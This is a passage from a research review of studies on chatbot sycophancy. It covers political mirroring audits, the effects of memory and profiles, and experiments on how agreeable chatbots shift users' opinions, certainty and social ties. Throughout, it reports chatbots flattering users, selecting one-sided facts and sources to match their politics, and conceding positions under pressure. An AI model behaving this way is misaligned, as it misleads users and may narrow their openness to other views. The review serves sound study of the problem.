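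The wording may explain part of the drop. A model could interpret the sentence as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would, which is closer to following an instruction than to flattery. Multiple-choice questions also don't allow the both-sides answers that most of the systems in Timoneda's study tended to give. A real user who got such an answer would at least see some arguments against her view.

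Törnberg and Schimmel raise a problem for all audits that compare answers with a chatbot's "default" view. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Even with no information about that person, the models picked the option Democrats favored 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. So the default answer may itself partly mirror the presumed views of such a person.

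### Simulated users who argue

*AI Pandering*, an audit by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, tried to imitate users who argue for their views in conversation without naming their party or answering surveys. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the users. It had five political personas, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, and played each in three tones: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. The simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with Grok and with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. They never stated their ideology, but tried to win the chatbot over to their positions.

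The first of the three main measures was which news sources the chatbots recommended. Liberal and conservative personas received clearly different lists. Grok recommended Fox News to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did, but both adapted their lists to the user. Book recommendations also varied by persona. Grok recommended Naomi Klein almost exclusively to the progressive activist, and both chatbots recommended George Orwell mostly to the right-wing populist. These recommendations could matter more for closed belief groups than the conversation itself, because they affect what people read after the chat.

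The second measure was agreement. Each simulated user ended the conversation with one code word if it judged that it had convinced the chatbot and another if it judged that it never would. According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and pandering was strongest with extreme and confrontational personas.

These percentages probably overstate how often the chatbots changed sides. The simulated user decided whether it had won, and it was a language model that may itself be inclined to see agreement. Many of the views it defended were also easy to agree with. For example, the mainstream conservative held that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, which a chatbot could accept without changing its position. A chatbot's agreement with one user also doesn't show what it would have said to another.

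The results seem to contain little error from simulated users drifting toward the chatbot's views, which would have produced agreement without any pandering. Bisbee and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations, and it found that users had held their positions in more than 85% of cases for most combinations of persona, tone and topic. The confrontational users almost never gave way.

The researchers also compared each user message with the chatbot's reply, using a similarity score that is higher when two passages have related meanings. Replies resembled the message they answered more than they resembled messages from the same persona in other conversations. But a high score is weak evidence of agreement, because a relevant objection would also score high. For example, "Rent caps slow down building" and "rent caps don't slow down building" are nearly identical in wording and subject.

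For the third measure, confidence in facts, the researchers asked the chatbots after the conversations to rate from 0 to 100 how confident we can be that the 2020 elections were secure, that global warming is man-made and that vaccines don't cause autism. The ratings varied with the persona. Their open-ended answers varied less, and mostly on elections. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to the extreme conservative persona in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, and to centrists and liberals in more than 85%. Most of the remaining answers also denied it, but in softer terms, such as that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. Both chatbots answered no to nearly every persona when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good.

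So the chatbots mostly gave the same facts but expressed different levels of confidence in them. Users who judge the strength of the evidence by that confidence could still come to see an opposing view as more or less worth hearing.

### How fast mirroring appears and whether it lasts

In the audit by Bisbee and colleagues, pandering was visible early in a conversation and then grew slowly. The similarity score rose by 0.0016 per turn, so ten turns added only 0.016, while the averages for different personas and tones ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Most of the growth came from extreme conservatives, whose messages and the chatbot's replies started further apart. Because the score is a weak measure of agreement, these results show at most that the chatbots didn't need a long conversation to adapt.

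Some of the adaptation carried over to the next topic. The researchers randomized the order of topics, and the first reply on a new topic was more similar to the user's message by 0.01 for each topic already discussed. Timoneda tested carry-over more directly by asking about gun control at the end of the abortion conversations. Only Grok's answers on gun control followed the views the user had revealed on abortion.

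In both tests, the chatbot was responding to a growing conversation. Whether it remembers Ruth from one Sunday to the next depends instead on what the product stores about her.

The simulated users were also unusually clear and consistent about their politics, so Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit. As a check, they analyzed WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real people and older ChatGPT models. They listed 60 pairs of terms with roughly the same meaning, one liberal and one conservative, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", and scored each user's and each chatbot's language from −1 (all liberal terms) to 1 (all conservative terms). They excluded conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

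Across 7,674 conversations, each additional point in the user's score was associated with a chatbot score 0.32 points higher. When comparing conversations from the same user, the figure was 0.42. Many repeat users switched between conservative and liberal wording, and the chatbot's wording tended to switch with them. The chatbot therefore seems to have been responding to the current conversation more than to a settled picture of the user.

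This measure captures framing at most. A chatbot asked about the "death tax" may repeat the term because using a person's own words makes the answer easier to follow, and it could still defend the tax.

### What memory and profiles add

A chatbot that remembers its users has more to mirror, and this effect is best tested with real conversation histories. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave various models either the full conversations or a short profile based on them, and compared the results with answers given without context.

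The test for agreement used ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the poster behaved badly in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a profile (points) | Change with full conversations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
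| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three models, a short profile of the student raised agreement much more than the conversations it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and that instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some apparent adaptation to a user may be a side effect of long inputs. GPT-5.1's results show that neither effect is inevitable.

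To test political mirroring, Jain and colleagues had two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, explain one policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a 4-point scale. On average, explanations written with access to a student's conversations were no closer to the student's views than those written without it. But the models also had to guess each student's politics, and the more accurate the student found the guess, the closer the explanations were. Explanations were about 0.4 points closer for Claude and 0.24 for GPT when the student found the guess very accurate than when the model hadn't inferred anything.

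Most students had probably used the chatbot mainly for coursework and everyday advice, which reveals little about their politics. Ruth talks about rents every week, so a model could easily predict her view. But the difference may be partly spurious, because accurate predictions were not assigned at random. A student who recognized herself in the model's description may also have been more likely to recognize herself in its explanations.

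Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial products, so they built their own profiles. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's actual memory and custom instructions. The researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT's answers reflected the politics it could infer, and it sometimes recommended going to church. Without any statements, its answers were most similar to those it gave left-leaning users.

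Giving a chatbot more information about a user doesn't always make it more deferential. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, added invented user profiles to prompts for nine models. The profiles included details such as age, education and personality but no political opinions. Another model then compared answers written with and without a profile. If profiles made no difference, it would have picked each kind half the time.

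When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was judged more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's way of seeing the problem in only 27%. The models used information about the user to suggest that the problem lay elsewhere. Personalization made answers to the Reddit stories warmer but didn't change who got the blame.

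Personalization had the opposite effect in debates. A model first argued for a position, and the user then said they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. The personalized reply was more receptive to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. In Qwen3 235B, the one model tested further, demographic details alone caused this effect, while the same amount of neutral text did not.

Kelley and Riedl also had two copies of Qwen3 argue for ten rounds. The copy defending a position gave it up more often as the rounds went on. Giving that copy its opponent's profile didn't significantly change how often this happened, but it gave up its position more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience. Those debates changed the arguments as well as the information about the user, so the increase may just be due to the stories being persuasive.

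Knowing Ruth well might make a chatbot challenge her more when she asks for advice on whether to move to a cheaper flat, but give in when she argues with it about the rent cap. Most of the worry about closed belief groups concerns the second kind of conversation.

### Whether chatbots pull people toward the center

John Burn-Murdoch reached a more reassuring conclusion in his *Financial Times* article "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". According to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, all the major chatbots tended to nudge users back toward the political center. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that the article's evidence comes from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

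James Rosen-Birch describes Burn-Murdoch's method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions based on the survey, and had them discuss politics with well-known chatbots. He then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's response.

The formula in this analysis guarantees that every user moves toward the chatbot, and the analysis did not observe anyone changing their mind. The 20% figure is also hard to defend. Rosen-Birch traces it to experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose chatbots were instructed to persuade. An ordinary chatbot without such instructions might have much less influence.

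Rosen-Birch also objects that the analysis ignored sycophancy. This objection seems only partly fair. If the simulated users revealed their opinions, the chatbots could mirror them, and any mirroring would have affected the responses that Burn-Murdoch averaged. The 20% weight affects how far users move, but the direction depends on whether those responses were more moderate than the users.

Mirroring and moderation are in fact compatible. Let x be the user's opinion, d the opinion the chatbot would express to a stranger, and m the share of the distance between them that it covers to accommodate the user. Its answer is then

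c = d + m · (x − d)

Under the standard pairwise rule, her opinion then changes by

μ · (c − x) = μ · (1 − m) · (d − x)

Suppose the chatbot's default on rents is 0.50 and μ is 0.2, as in Burn-Murdoch's calculation. Without mirroring, one conversation moves Ruth from 0.70 to 0.66. If the chatbot shifts halfway toward her view, to 0.60, she moves only to 0.68. An audit would record clear sycophancy in the second case, even though the chatbot still moderated her view.

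GPT-5.5's answers on abortion fit this intermediate case. It scored 6.8 with users it knew nothing about, and averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. If those two groups stand at 10 and 0, its answers moved half of the way toward the liberal users and a little under a third of the way toward the conservative users. Under the averaging rule, both groups would become more moderate. But Timoneda found that strongly conservative users received a mix of liberal, neutral and conservative answers, so despite the average, some of them got answers close to their own views.

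Chatbots also pull users toward their default position, which may not be the center. A user at 5.5 who heard an answer at 6.8 would become slightly more extreme. The leanings of chatbots therefore matter even to someone worried only about mirroring. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

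A chatbot's defaults and its mirroring can both change with a new release. Timoneda had asked Grok 3 the same abortion questions in February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position, it strongly mirrored users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 mirrored only conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, the average score changed little, from 5.1 to 4.7. The main audit tested six systems available at the start of July, so its results may not hold for models released later in the year.

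Under bounded confidence, where people ignore opinions too far from their own, partial mirroring could help a chatbot moderate people. Someone at 0.95 with a bound of 0.25 would ignore a chatbot that expressed an opinion of 0.50. A chatbot that came halfway, to 0.725, would be within her range and could draw her toward the middle. This advantage disappears with the curve that Keijzer and colleagues fitted to Facebook users, but the difference is small. She would move about 0.042 toward the chatbot at 0.50 and 0.034 toward the one at 0.725.

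## Experiments with a single conversation

Experiments can show whether mirroring changes people's views, but the results depend heavily on what the comparison group does. Suppose supporters of rent caps end up 5 points more supportive, on a 100-point scale, after an agreeable chat than after a critical one. The agreeable chat may have raised their support by 5 points, the critical one may have lowered it by 5, or each may account for part of the difference. Adding a third group that didn't discuss rents would show which.

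### Agreeable chats about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was instructed to validate and affirm their views on gun control, and another group's was instructed to question those views. A third group used the default chatbot, and the comparison group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

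In the main results, which Iyer quotes, the affirming chatbot made people 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the questioning chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme than the comparison group. The default chatbot didn't make people significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. The paper's abstract mentions only the affirming and questioning chatbots, so readers could easily mistake the results for a finding about ordinary ChatGPT.

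The first experiment had about 270 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect of the default chatbot. But the second experiment had 1,019 people discuss abortion, immigration or universal healthcare, and it also included a default chatbot, this time GPT-5. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the research as a whole found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

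The affirming chatbot had small effects. If each point is a hundredth of the opinion scale, one chat would move Ruth from 0.70 to about 0.73 and raise her certainty from 60 to 64. Tom, at 0.50, would still be within her bound of 0.25. A second chat with the same effect would put him just outside it, but nobody in these experiments had a second chat on the same issue.

Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This supports an assumption of both Bayesian models of sycophancy, that the user mistakes evidence selected to suit her for a fair sample. The support is limited, because someone can call a chatbot unbiased and still give its agreement little weight.

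### A chatbot with instructions to disagree

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) also had people talk to a chatbot that opposed them, but measured how much the chatbot's position shifted as well as the person's. They gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Participants rated their agreement and then debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. In the personalized version, the chatbot also had information about the participant, including their age, occupation, self-description and written opinion on the topic.

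The comparison group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The table shows how far opinions moved on a five-point scale.

| Group | Participants | Average change in participants | Average change in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement | 83 | 0.75 | None |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalized chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

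The paper says that it analyzed 259 people, but these groups add up to 249.

Neither group that debated a chatbot changed significantly more than the comparison group, which spent a similar length of time reading and thinking. The comparison group had also encountered the opposing side, so the debates may still have had an effect.

The averages also don't show direction. A one-point change counts the same whether the participant moved toward the chatbot, moved away from it, or wavered for no particular reason. A separate count of who closed the gap is more informative. In 44 of the 84 debates with the standard chatbot, the participant and chatbot ended up closer mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 22 mainly because the participant did. In 13, the gap stayed the same or grew.

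On average, the standard chatbot started 3.46 points away from the participant's position, out of a possible 4, and moved about a third of the way toward it. The personalized one moved about two fifths of the way. These shares correspond to m in the earlier formula for a chatbot that partly accommodates its user, and they are similar to what Timoneda's audit found for GPT-5.5 on abortion. Unlike GPT-5.5, however, these chatbots were instructed to disagree.

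Some of this movement may not have been sycophancy. One participant said their school's community service requirement had led them to fall in love with volunteering, and the chatbot conceded that a requirement can have that effect, as a fair-minded person might have. Jiang and colleagues measured the chatbot's final position by giving the model the whole conversation and asking it to rate its agreement, so good arguments and mere insistence could both have changed the rating.

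Participants noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to their views but underestimated how far. They also rated the personalized chatbot as no more sycophantic than the standard one, although it moved further. If Ruth asked a chatbot to argue against rent caps, she could therefore think her view had held up against stronger opposition than it had.

### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

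*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, reports a March 2026 experiment with 1,510 American adults and 30 decision tasks. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. Other tasks included forecasting the stock market, working out a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

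Each participant did ten of the tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then either decided immediately or first chatted with a chatbot for about three minutes. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way they were leaning. Half of the chatbots had a neutral instruction to be friendly and brief. The others also had instructions to help the participant feel confident about their leaning. Every participant experienced all three conditions, on different tasks.

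Even the default chatbot favored the participant's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. With the extra instruction, that share rose to 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann then compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the average decisions of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot moved people who had leaned toward the higher option down by 0.113, and people who had leaned toward the lower option up by 0.103. The change in the gap between them was therefore

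−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The default chatbot agreed with people but still narrowed the gap between their decisions by about a fifth. The more sycophantic version changed the gap by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Compared with the default, the extra sycophancy pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel the chat's moderating effect.

They suggest that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. A person who leans toward an option has probably already thought of more reasons for it than against it, so an opposing argument is more likely to be new to her. Suppose Ruth knows three quarters of the arguments for rent caps but only a quarter of those against, and that only new arguments affect her. If a chatbot gives her six arguments for caps and four against, she hears on average 1.5 new arguments for caps and three new ones against. She becomes more moderate, although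 most of what the chatbot told her supported her view. If it gives her eight for and two against, she hears on average two new arguments for caps and 1.5 against, so her view hardly changes. These numbers are made up, but the two chatbots gave arguments for and against in close to these proportions.

The chats also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Random or careless answers could also have narrowed the gap between the two groups, but they wouldn't have improved accuracy. Randomness may still explain some of the narrowing in the three tasks with only two options, where it tends to shrink the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with how sure people were that one option was better, the overall reduction fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. The gap still shrank, but 0.21 probably overstates the effect.

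Participants became more certain of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more, even though it seems to have improved accuracy less. Many participants had become surer of a more moderate decision, but researchers who measured only certainty would have concluded that both chatbots entrenched people's views.

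### Forecasts by experts and a comparison of models

Most experts didn't expect this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% also predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's decisions further apart. Most of the few who expected it to bring decisions closer together thought that sycophancy would backfire, for example because people would see through it and reconsider, but more sycophancy meant less moderation. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the chatbot would moderate people's decisions and that its sycophancy would weaken that effect.

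To check whether the experiment's chatbots were unusually restrained, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the suggested opening messages for all 30 tasks, in both directions, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbots, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and all were less sycophantic than the versions with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024.

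This comparison covers only each model's first reply to a stranger. Jain and colleagues found that a profile of the user can make some models much more agreeable, so a chatbot that has talked to Ruth for months may favor her side more than any of the 54 did. Timoneda's audit also found that how much a model mirrors its user depends heavily on the political topic, and none of the 30 tasks was about a familiar partisan dispute.

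The experiment offers a little evidence about repeated use, since each participant had six or seven chats in about an hour. The moderating effect was no smaller in the last five tasks than in the first five. It was also larger among people who used AI tools at least weekly than among less frequent users, which we wouldn't expect if regular use had made them less responsive to opposing arguments. But the chats were about different tasks, and frequent users may differ from other people in other ways.

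### Arguments and flattery

An agreeable chatbot can select facts that support the user, praise the user, or both. Rathje and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some of the affirming and disagreeing chatbots provided facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. According to Iyer, people ended up more extreme with the affirming chatbot than with the disagreeing one when both gave facts, but there was no difference when neither did. Validation mainly made the chats more enjoyable.

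The researchers conclude that one-sided facts drive the effect on extremity. However, comparing affirming chatbots with disagreeing ones can't show how much each type contributed to the difference. Facts against people's views may have made them more moderate, while facts in favor had little effect.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. Participants used an AI search tool. The experiment separately varied whether the results favored or opposed this voting system and whether the tool's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected participants' attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew something about ranked-choice voting.

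In this experiment, participants were randomly assigned information favoring one side or the other, so some people who liked ranked-choice voting got results against it. The strong effect of slanted information is therefore evidence of persuasion rather than mirroring. It still matters for mirroring because it shows how much a chatbot could influence people on an unfamiliar topic by choosing what to tell them. If Ruth had only a vague leaning on rent caps and the chatbot chose facts to match it, those facts might affect her more than any praise.

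Conlon and Schwardmann's results also fit this pattern. Across their tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's decisions better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, examples chosen to fit people's guesses seemed to do more harm than praise did. Making a chatbot less gushing without changing which facts it selects might therefore have little effect on users' opinions.

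### Quarrels with other people

The largest effects come from experiments about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. On open-ended requests for advice, 39% of the human answers they collected approved of the user's actions, and the models' approval rate was on average "47% higher".

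That phrase almost certainly means 47 percentage points, which would put the models at 86%, because the paper labels each model's result with its difference from the 39% baseline. If it meant 47% of 39%, the models would be at about 57%. The 49% figure in the version later published in *Science* is ambiguous in the same way. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely than a human", which sounds relative. But according to Briefly's *Chats with sycophantic AI make you less kind to others*, people approved in about 40% of cases and most models in more than 80%, which would mean the models approved about twice as often as people did.

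These rates leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, that left only 885 of the 3,027 requests. Across all their answers, the models explicitly approved 14% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows the differences on seven-point scales.

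| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they had been | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they knew what had happened and had already formed an opinion. According to PsyPost, the published version reports three experiments with more than two thousand people, and the first two used imagined conflicts.

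Both numbers in the last column are differences between people who talked to an approving chatbot and people who talked to a condemning one. No group talked to a neutral chatbot or to no chatbot at all, so the numbers don't show how much of the difference came from approval. In figures that Iyer quotes from Rathje and colleagues, an affirming chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points relative to a chat about pets, but the gap between the affirming and questioning chatbots was 4.96 points. If the proportions were similar here, approval would account for only about half of each difference. The approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did, but the condemning one was much harsher than the chatbots most people use.

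Cheng and colleagues call the first outcome "conviction", but it is closer to what this report calls position. Participants rated how right or wrong they had been, so a move from 4 to 5 means that someone thought better of her own behavior, and she could have been equally sure of both answers.

The approving chatbot also mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. This could contribute to belief enclaves even if nobody becomes less open. Suppose Ruth snaps at Tom over lunch and asks a chatbot whether she should apologize. If it tells her that she did nothing wrong, and she and Tom stop having lunch together, she loses the person most likely to change her mind about rents. The experiments measured people's intentions, not their actions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a later study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues,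 followed people for three weeks.

### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to contradict one another, but they asked different questions about different chatbots.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | What it measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Affirming | Chat about pets | Extremity and certainty | Both rose |
| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | Extremity | No significant rise |
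| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chat | Position and certainty | Decisions moved closer together, certainty rose |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | No chat | Position and certainty | Gap unchanged, certainty rose more |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving | Condemning chatbot | Position on own behavior, willingness to make amends | People felt more in the right and less willing |
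| Jiang and colleagues | Opposing | Reading an opposing statement | Size of change in position | No significant difference |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Slanted, flattering or both | The other versions | Position | Slant had a strong effect, flattery a smaller one |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate default chatbots from instructed ones. No experiment in the table found that a default chatbot made people more extreme on average. Both Rathje and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann found that a more agreeable chatbot can leave people more extreme, or less moderate, than a less agreeable one. However, Rathje and colleagues found no such difference when neither chatbot gave facts. The two sets of results differ in how much agreement it takes to make people more extreme than they would have been with no relevant chat.

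Conlon and Schwardmann's data allow a rough estimate of the share of supporting arguments above which a chatbot would widen the gap. Across their tasks and chatbots, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with a gap about 0.011 standard deviations wider. At 77%, the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.03 standard deviations, so the effect would reach zero at about 80%. A chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly as much as the default chatbot narrowed it. This assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond most of the data, which it may not. But an instruction to affirm someone's views on gun control could easily push the share above 80%, which would account for the rise in extremity in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

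The topic probably matters too. In the example with new arguments, the chatbot made Ruth more moderate because she knew far more arguments for rent caps than against them. But Americans have argued about gun control for decades, and many people on each side can recite the other side's case. If Ruth already knew three quarters of the arguments on each side of the rent cap debate, the chatbot's six arguments for caps and four against would give her 1.5 new arguments for and one against, making her slightly more extreme. She would also learn little, which fits the small effects on political attitudes.

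This reasoning suggests that the moderating effect could fade with repeated use. After enough Sundays, Ruth would have heard all the objections to rent caps that her chatbot usually raises, so further chats would no longer moderate her views. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment couldn't show this because each of the six or seven chats was about a different decision.

It is harder to tell how much the results depend on measuring choices instead of attitudes. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved real money, so people had a reason to take an inconvenient argument seriously. Someone moving a slider on gun control has no money at stake, and after a pleasant chat she might express a stronger opinion than she would act on. But the two kinds of experiment also differed in their topics and instructions. To separate these explanations, researchers could use the same chatbots on the same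 political issue and let some participants back their opinion with money, for example by dividing a donation between two campaigns.

The most consistent result is that people became more certain. This happened with the affirming chatbots of Rathje and colleagues and with both of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots, whether people became more extreme or more moderate. It fits the Bayesian models' prediction that agreement makes people surer. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became more accurate on average, so some of their extra certainty may have been justified.

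### The missing measurement of openness

These experiments provide evidence on position, extremity and certainty, but the third link in the hypothesis is about openness. None of them measured the latitude of acceptance, or tested whether people who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot responded less to someone who disagreed.

The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a model to label each point in a debate where someone's stance changed. Participants changed their stance less often as the debates went on. That could mean they were becoming less open, but the chatbot may just have run out of new arguments, or moved so close to their views that little was left to argue about. The same decline occurred with a chatbot that was supposed to disagree, so it isn't evidence about mirroring.

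A direct test would need only one more step after the agreeable chat, neutral chat or chat about pets. All participants would read a short argument for a position a set distance from their current view, and the researchers would record how far each group's views moved.

Such an experiment would have to be large. According to the fitted curve, the Facebook users studied by Keijzer and colleagues would have moved about 0.03 toward an opinion as far away as Tom's right after reading a post. If an agreeable chat halved that shift, and individual shifts had a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even two groups would require nearly as many people as Rathje and colleagues had in all three experiments, and the experiment would test only one distance.

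## Trials over several weeks and records of real use

Ruth talks to her chatbot every Sunday, but most people in the experiments so far had one conversation, or a few within an hour. To find out whether effects accumulate, researchers have to follow people who use a chatbot repeatedly.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report a three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They also ran shorter experiments on why an agreeable chatbot might compete with friends. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value different kinds of support from either someone close to them or a chatbot. They valued sympathy and encouragement much more from the person (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but valued information about equally from both.

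In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher on sympathy (by 0.54 standard deviations) and encouragement (by 0.73), the kinds of support people mostly want from friends, but no higher on information.

In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice. After talking to one of the chatbots, they predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26). If Ruth feels that way after her Sunday chats, she may have lunch with Tom as usual and never bring up rents.

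In the trial, the researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with people by default, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over the three weeks and chose a topic for each from a list of 16. Every topic involved a possibly unwise choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

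The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
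| Preference for close people over the chatbot as a source of advice | −0.19 | Yes |

Intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong, is the closest of these outcomes to openness. Three weeks of agreement had no detectable effect on it, even on topics where agreement could easily have done harm. This is evidence against a large effect on openness, but with about 340 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation. People may also be poor judges of their own humility. Ruth could sincerely say that she might be wrong about many things and still not change her view when Tom disagrees with her about rents.

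The sycophantic chatbot also did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did, although it left them more certain than the challenging one. Ratings of certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. In the single-conversation experiments, by contrast, certainty rose more consistently than any other outcome, but those experiments compared a relevant chat with a chat about pets or with no chat. Talking a problem through with a neutral chatbot may also make people more certain, in which case comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one would hide the increase.

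The flat trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because participants could discuss a friendship one day and their sleep the next, and a rating about sleep wouldn't show greater certainty about the friendship. Ruth returns to the same issue every week, so a trial of her situation would have people discuss one issue 12 times and rate their certainty about it each time.

The fall in satisfaction was small, from 5.70 with the neutral chatbot to 5.51 with the sycophantic one on a seven-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people came to judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points. The difference between the two gaps statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. However,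 the researchers randomized the chatbots and not the feeling of being understood, so something else about the conversations could have both narrowed the gap and lowered satisfaction.

### Friends, arguments and the routes to an enclave

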